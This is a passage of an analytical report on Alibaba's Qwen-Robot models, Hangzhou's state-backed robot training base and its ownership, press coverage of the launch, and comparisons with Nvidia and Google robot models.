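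The base collects training data in the two usual ways, according to Xinhua's *Lab meets real world at China's robot "vocational school"* (2026). Staff either steer robots by remote control or do the task themselves in data gloves and a motion-capture suit. The second method is cheaper, but developers must then translate human movements into robot ones. Developers also practise the task in a simulator, then test whether the model still works in the mock workplace. If a robot drops boxes that it handled well in simulation, the team can record more examples of the movement that failed.

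Collecting data from humanoids is slow. *People's Daily*'s *走出实验室，机器人迎来中试“考场”* (2026) quotes Li Xingteng, deputy general manager of the company that runs the base, as saying that collecting whole-body data from a humanoid takes one or two people. Even a simple movement takes thousands of examples, and less than half of the recorded data is usable. At that rate, 20 hours of usable recordings would take more than 40 hours of robot time and 40 to 80 hours of staff time.

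The base tries to spread these costs. It lends robots for free or at low cost, publishes some of its data and gives companies access to shared models and computing. The founder of Chingmu, a motion-capture company at the base, says that training data for one use of a robot used to cost a company more than 10 million yuan. Chingmu has an interest in the base's success, because it sells equipment for recording such data and its orders have roughly doubled in the past year. It is unclear how much a typical user now saves.

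The base's staff also do development work. One company wanted robots to sort goods but couldn't find a suitable product, so Unitree supplied the robots, the company provided a sorting line, and the base's engineers developed the software that lets the robots move the bins. Transfar, a logistics group, runs a mock warehouse with Unitree, where wheeled humanoids pick, scan and carry goods. The base has also arranged insurance for damage to robots and for injuries or damage they cause to others.

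How well the training works is less clear. The base is also a showroom, according to Xinhua's *A glimpse of National Pilot Base for Embodied AI Applications in Hangzhou* (2026), and nearly all the published accounts come from state media. They report numbers of robots and mock workplaces but no success rates. Xinhua counted nearly 40 companies at work on opening day, while *People's Daily* reported in July that the base had attracted nearly 30. The counts may differ because one includes occasional users.

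A better measure would be how many robots keep working at a customer's site for several months after training. Xinhua's *探访国家级“机器人职校”* (2026) mentions robots that direct traffic near West Lake, make coffee and inspect electrical substations, but doesn't show how much of their training happened at the base or how often they need help.

### Who owns and funds the base

The base has a national title but belongs mainly to companies owned by local government. *向参股公司增资暨关联交易* (2026), a stock-exchange filing by Unitree, lists the operating company's shareholders and describes a plan to raise another 200 million yuan.

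| Shareholder | Current stake | New investment (million yuan) | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou High-tech Kechuang Group | 50% | 73 | 41% |
| Hangzhou Data Group | 36% | 39 | 25% |
| Unitree | 10% | 20 | 10% |
| Transfar | 4% | 8 | 4% |
| Hangzhou Jushen Wuxian, an investment partnership | – | 60 | 20% |

The two state-owned groups together hold 86% and would hold 66% after the new investment. The plan still needs approval from the authorities that supervise state assets, and the partnership had not received any money from its own investors when Unitree filed the document on 28 October.

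Users pay the base's operating company very little. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 450,000 yuan, and it lost 15.2 million yuan. At the end of September it had assets of 316 million yuan and liabilities of 284 million, equal to about 90% of its assets. Some of these liabilities could be government grants, because Chinese companies often record a grant as a liability until they have used it. The accounts therefore don't show how much public money the base has received.

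Li describes an arrangement in which the state builds the stage, companies perform and the market sets the prices. The market's role is still small. The base brings in so little revenue that it depends on its owners and creditors, and it would have to charge users far more to support itself.

Zhejiang's party secretary visited the base on 4 June, and the province's governor had already led a meeting about its construction. China's first local regulation specifically on embodied robots came into force in Hangzhou on 1 May 2026. The 2025 draft made the city's development and reform department responsible for planning the industry and provided for tolerant but careful regulation.

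Unitree is a shareholder in the base and supplies it with robots, and its founder helps lead the national standards committee. 宇树科技's *关于新增2026年度日常关联交易预计额度的公告* (2026), an earlier Unitree filing, says that the company expects to sell the operator up to 10 million yuan of products in 2026. Unitree plans to invest another 20 million yuan, so up to half of that could come back as sales. The arrangement is legal and Unitree has disclosed it, but developers who train on whatever robots the base can lend them may end up designing for Unitree's machines.

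### Alibaba's link to the base

Alibaba isn't a named shareholder of the operating company, but it owned shares in Unitree before Unitree's listing, which gives it a small indirect interest. According to the Sina Finance article, Unitree's third-largest outside investor held 5.45%, and Alibaba wasn't among the top three. Since Unitree owns 10% of the operator, Alibaba's indirect share of the base was at most about 0.5%.

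Ant Group, Alibaba's affiliate, has a looser connection. TechNode's *AgiBot and Ant Group launch joint venture focused on AI and robotics* (2025) reports that subsidiaries of Ant and AgiBot set up a robotics company in Hangzhou with Transfar and a humanoid-robot centre in Zhejiang. Transfar has a stake in the base, but this gives neither Ant nor Alibaba control over it. Eighteen leading companies have joined an alliance around the base, though it is unclear whether Alibaba is one of them.

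The acknowledgements in the two technical reports are therefore the strongest evidence of a connection. They show that people working on RobotManip and RobotNav used robots and space from the base. The work probably began before the base officially opened, since the reports came out only a month later and other companies had been there since 2025. The exhibition hall with mock rooms where the Qwen team tested RobotNav may have been the base's own showroom, which has similar settings.

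The Qwen team could test its work without Alibaba having to buy the robots or build the rooms. If the base charged Alibaba less than the full cost, it gave the company a small subsidy. Dividing the operator's entire nine-month loss among 40 companies gives about 380,000 yuan each, roughly what Alibaba spends on long-lived assets in one minute. The actual benefit could be larger or smaller, but saving money was hardly the reason to use the base. Saving time was probably more important, because preparing the same variety of robots and rooms would have taken months.

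The acknowledgement covers only help with the tests, in the form of equipment and space. Research papers normally name a grant by its funder and project number, so this is not evidence that the state funded the models. It also doesn't suggest that officials chose the models' design or decided when Alibaba would release them. The base serves dozens of companies, including competitors, so Alibaba's admission doesn't show that it is a state project.

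Alibaba also had its own reasons to develop Qwen-Robot. Embodied AI was already a national priority when Lin Junyang announced the robotics team, and the policy may have made the decision easier, but Lin's stated reasons were technical. No evidence of state direction has become public, such as a government contract for the models, a research grant to the Qwen team or an official plan that assigned the work to Alibaba.

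## How the press described the launch

Most reporters presented Qwen-Robot as Alibaba's entry into a race, but they disagreed about where it was heading. Some of their wording matches Alibaba's press release, which called the company a "frontrunner in the agentic AI era". Nvidia and Google already had robot models when Alibaba launched its suite, and both released newer ones in November 2026.

### What the reports stressed

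TechRadar ran the most aggressive headline, *Look out Nvidia*, and wrote in it that Alibaba "looks to strike ahead in agentic race". The article itself is much more careful and never uses the word "agentic". Its author, Rahim Amir, writes that nobody can assume either company's models are better until someone compares them directly. Amir sees the launch as an attempt to build an ecosystem for Chinese robotics companies, like the one Nvidia has built around its chips and software.

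Amir argues that China wants to stop depending on American technology. American export rules give Chinese companies good reason to try, but Qwen-Robot is a poor example of that effort. The Qwen team trained RobotNav on Nvidia's H100 chips and ran it on Nvidia's onboard computer for robots, so a Chinese company that copied this setup would still have to buy from Nvidia.

Alibaba owns the *South China Morning Post*, as Chen discloses in the article. Chen describes Alibaba as joining a global race to bring AI into the physical world. Outlets that Alibaba doesn't own had already used this wording, so ownership probably doesn't explain it. A bigger problem is that Chen presents the three models as interconnected layers, with RobotWorld letting a robot simulate a scene before it acts. The Qwen team has proposed this use but hasn't shown it working with RobotManip.

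Reuters published a single sentence on the launch. In *Alibaba unveils AI models for robots, amid shift from chatbots to agents*, Baptista linked the launch to the Chinese technology industry's move towards "the more lucrative business of agents".

The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils AI models for robots as China’s focus shifts to agents* wrongly puts RynnBrain at the centre of the launch. DAMO Academy had released that model on 10 February, as Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Robot ‘Brain,’ Raising Stakes in Embodied AI Race* (2026) reported at the time. The Next Web's article also treats Qwen3.7-Max, a language model from May, as part of the same announcement, and it names none of the three Qwen-Robot models. It does note that Alibaba had not given prices or named any customers.

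In eWeek, Jungco advises managers who plan technology budgets to prepare for robot AI as another kind of computing work, with its own needs for simulation, data controls and safety monitoring. The advice is sensible but early, since Alibaba had only unnamed pilot customers. Jungco also specifies that RobotManip's first place on RoboChallenge was on the generalist track, a detail that Alibaba's release and several other reports leave out.

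Chinese financial and trade reporters paid more attention to the technology. On Wallstreetcn, 李 emphasised transfer between robots and explained the shared 80-slot form and the camera-relative movements. 李 also reported that two versions of RobotManip, codenamed Lira and Atlas, took the top two places on RoboChallenge. If so, DM0 was the best entry from another company rather than the overall runner-up.

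Two of 李's claims are too generous to Alibaba. 李 says RobotManip needs only a little feedback to adapt to new hardware, but in Alibaba's own transfer test it failed about three times in four on unfamiliar arms. 李 also says the team trained it entirely on open data. The robot recordings and the videos of people were open, but the image-and-text examples included proprietary material.

Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models* (2026), written for the car industry, calls RobotManip the hands, RobotNav the feet and RobotWorld the brain. The first two labels fit well, but the third is strange because RobotWorld generates video and doesn't decide what the robot should do. In Alibaba's demonstrations, a general Qwen model made those decisions.

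TechNode covered the launch in a few neutral paragraphs with no race at all.

### Where the word "agentic" came from

In its press release, reposted by Mid-East.Info, Alibaba described itself as shifting its focus from "simple chatbots to autonomous agents" in both the digital and the physical world. Reuters and The Next Web used the same contrast between chatbots and agents. They may have taken it from the release, though they could also have arrived at it independently, because many Chinese companies were making the same change.

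The "Agentic Era" slogan was already several weeks old at the launch. Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era* (2026), issued on 20 May 2026, promoted the company's chips and cloud services. Google DeepMind (2025) had already applied the word "agentic" to robots in September 2025, when it introduced Gemini Robotics 1.5 and wrote about deploying "agentic AI robots" responsibly.

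Alibaba calls itself a "frontrunner" in the release without explaining why. The claim covers its whole AI business, so even if it is fair for office agents or shopping assistants, it wouldn't show that Alibaba leads in robotics.

### Which parts are agentic

None of the three models plans tasks or calls tools, so none is an agent when it works alone.

RobotNav comes closest because the Qwen team designed it as a tool for one, according to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*. It chooses the path within each call, but not what to look for or when to give up.

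RobotManip turns an instruction into arm movements. It can try again if an object slips, but it doesn't break a large job into smaller ones. RobotWorld would at most be a tool for a planner.

"Agentic" is therefore a reasonable description of the complete navigation system, including the general Qwen model used for planning, but it is misleading for the suite as a whole. A robot maker that adopted only RobotManip would get a better way to move an arm but would still need an agent from elsewhere.

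The distinction matters because a planner can make a robot much more reliable. Nvidia tested its GR00T 2 model on assembling three kinds of toy, with 100 attempts at each. The model succeeded 71 to 84 times on its own, depending on the toy, and 97 or 98 times when a reasoning model checked its progress and dealt with dropped parts. 易 (2026) reports these results in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* ("Nvidia's summer, the embodied-model companies' winter?"), an article for the Chinese business site Huxiu. Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a similar comparison for RobotManip.

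### TechRadar's claim about a single benchmark

Amir writes that Alibaba's scores are "self-reported from exactly one benchmark", meaning RoboChallenge. Both parts of this are wrong.

Alibaba mentions dozens of benchmarks in its release, and the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* alone covers several besides RoboChallenge. Of these, RoboChallenge relies least on Alibaba's own reporting, because RoboChallenge staff run the robots, while Alibaba ran most of the other tests itself.

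Amir was right that nobody had directly compared Qwen-Robot with Cosmos 3, the Nvidia model in the article. But the Qwen team had tested RobotManip against GR00T N1.7, its closest Nvidia counterpart in June, and RobotManip scored much higher on the same tests. Nvidia has since replaced GR00T N1.7 with a very different model, so that comparison is out of date.

### What Nvidia and Google offer

Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that handle language, images, video, sound and robot actions in one architecture. One part reasons step by step, as a language model does, and another generates video and other output by gradually removing noise. Nvidia released the code and the trained models so developers could adapt them. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For* (2026) says the main commercial purpose is to generate artificial environments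 that replace expensive real-world recordings. Alibaba hopes to use RobotWorld the same way. In July, Nvidia added another version, Cosmos 3 Edge, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026).

Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November at a robotics conference in Austin. It is built on Cosmos and controls robots directly. It is a "world action model", which predicts the robot's next movements and the resulting video together. When it inserts a part into a slot, for instance, it predicts how the arm will move and what will happen when the part touches the slot.

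This design makes ordinary video of people much more useful. Such video shows what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or twists something, though it contains no motor commands. Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, more than 200 times as much as Alibaba used for RobotManip, and on 23,500 hours of recordings from remote-controlled robots. In one experiment, increasing the amount of human video raised the model's average progress on 72 real-robot tasks from 50% to 70%.

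GR00T 2 also learns new jobs quickly. Nvidia tested it on 50 tasks that the robot had never performed:

| Demonstrations per task | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 5 | 95% |

Five demonstrations take less than three minutes to record, and retraining takes about half an hour on a single consumer graphics card. In Alibaba's laboratory, RobotManip reached 88.6% after more than three hours of demonstrations per task. The tasks and robots differed, so these figures don't measure the exact gap between the models, but Alibaba hasn't published evidence of comparably fast learning.

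In *Practice Makes Precise*, Nvidia's own account, Docca (2026) presents the first row more flatteringly, writing that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks "at least once" without demonstrations. A robot that succeeded once and then failed repeatedly would count as completing a task, so the 40% average gives a better idea of what a user should expect.

Docca also reports that GR00T 2 ranks in the top three on four benchmarks, including RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, among models trained to produce robot movements. Foxconn is applying it to server manufacturing, and Siemens is evaluating it for industrial work. Nvidia planned to release the model's weights in December.

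Google's pitch is close to Alibaba's. On its *Gemini Robotics* page, Google DeepMind offers "the intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". By September 2025, Gemini Robotics 1.5 could take tasks its developers had demonstrated only on an ALOHA 2 robot and perform them on two other robots, one of them a humanoid. Nine months later, Alibaba's main claim for RobotManip was also that skills transfer between robots.

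On 30 July 2026, Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, announced a Google model that controls a robot's whole body "from feet to fingertips" and lets robots work together. The Robot Report's *Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics 2 enables full body control* (2026) adds that the model can operate a five-fingered hand with 22 independent movements on Apollo 2, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik. RobotManip's shared form sets aside only 12 slots for the fingers of each hand, so Alibaba would have to use spare slots to control a similar hand. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, found that the Google model's dexterity still lagged behind its other abilities.

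Google released a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, on the same day. Hansen and Xu (2026) say in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that it is better than its predecessor at understanding video, using tools and coordinating several robots. Alibaba uses general Qwen models for planning.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 came out on 10 November, a day after GR00T 2. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it Google's most capable vision-language-action model, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) adds that Google wants robots to learn faster.

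Since June, Nvidia has introduced one new control model and Google has introduced two. Both companies' models can run on humanoids, and Nvidia's can run on one made by Unitree, the G1. Alibaba has added a driving model but apparently no successor to RobotManip. Alibaba may still be competitive in navigation, where RobotNav set several records, but nobody appears to have tested RobotNav against the new Google and Nvidia models.

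### Who is racing, and towards what

Reporters have described Alibaba as part of a robotics race since at least October 2025, when Bloomberg covered the creation of the Qwen robotics team. They have defined the goal of the race in several ways, and which company leads depends on the definition.

| Source | What the race is for | Who seems to be ahead in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | AI-powered physical products | AgiBot and Unitree, by humanoids shipped |
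| Caixin | Machines with advanced reasoning | Unclear, though general models from American companies are improving fast |
| Chen | Moving AI from chatbots into the physical world | Too broad to judge |
| Jungco | The software layer for robots | Nvidia, by the range of its tools |
| TechRadar | "Agentic race" | Unclear, because the article doesn't define it |

In an agentic race, Alibaba's strongest rivals might be developers of general AI models rather than robotics companies. 易 reports that Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2, released on the same day as GR00T 2, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo's simulated two-armed tasks. Its predecessor had scored 27.6%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 74.8% on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab-120, and beat several specialised robot models. In November, OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into the team that builds its main models.

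These models are still too slow to control a robot continuously. GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to decide on each action, about 150 times as long as the fastest version of GR00T 2. That is too slow for catching a falling cup, but often fast enough for deciding which room to search next.

Some companies and reporters also treat the race as one between countries. In a press release, Nvidia presents its open models, including those for robotics, as a way to advance American technology leadership. But the industry does not divide neatly by nationality. Nvidia's model can run on a Chinese humanoid, which carries an Nvidia computer, and Alibaba trained RobotManip partly on recordings from Google's robots.

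Reliable work at customers' sites would be better evidence of leadership than any of these milestones. 易 notes that GR00T 2 and Claude Fable 5.2 have not yet been shown to work reliably for long periods in complex factories, and the same is true of Qwen-Robot.

### Is Qwen-Robot an operating system?

Decrypt, a technology news site, called the suite an operating system for robots. Android is the obvious comparison, since many competing phone makers use it instead of writing their own system. Alibaba presumably wants many robot makers to use Qwen in the same way.

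The best argument for the comparison to an operating system is RobotManip's shared form. An operating system hides the differences between devices, so an app developer doesn't need to know which company made a phone's camera. This form does something similar for robot arms by giving each type of joint or gripper movement a standard place.

But Android also allocates the processor and memory among programs, communicates with the hardware through drivers, and requires the owner's permission before an app can use the microphone. None of the three models manages the battery, installs other companies' programs or controls which of two programs may move an arm, so the robot's maker still has to provide these functions.

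An Android app generally works on a new phone without retraining, but RobotManip succeeds only about a quarter of the time on unfamiliar robot arms.

Google's power over phone makers comes mainly from its app store. Android's basic code is free, but makers need Google's approval to include the store, where customers expect to find their apps. Alibaba has no equivalent for robots. A maker that replaced RobotManip with GR00T 2 would have to retrain and retest its robots, but its customers wouldn't lose any apps.

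Nvidia is closer to having such a platform. On 21 October 2026, it expanded Isaac, its set of tools for robot developers, with a humanoid reference design, more data and software for running models on robots. *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) describes the aim as drawing more industrial robot makers into a single software stack. Nvidia also sells the computers that go inside the robots. A company that designs its robot around those computers, trains it in Isaac's simulator and starts from GR00T 2 would find it expensive to switch to another platform.

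TechRadar itself compares Qwen-Robot to CUDA, the software programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. That comparison fits the industry better than the one with Android, because CUDA makes money for Nvidia by keeping developers on its hardware. Alibaba's equivalent would be robot models that work best on its own chips or cloud, but Qwen-Robot doesn't yet work best on either.
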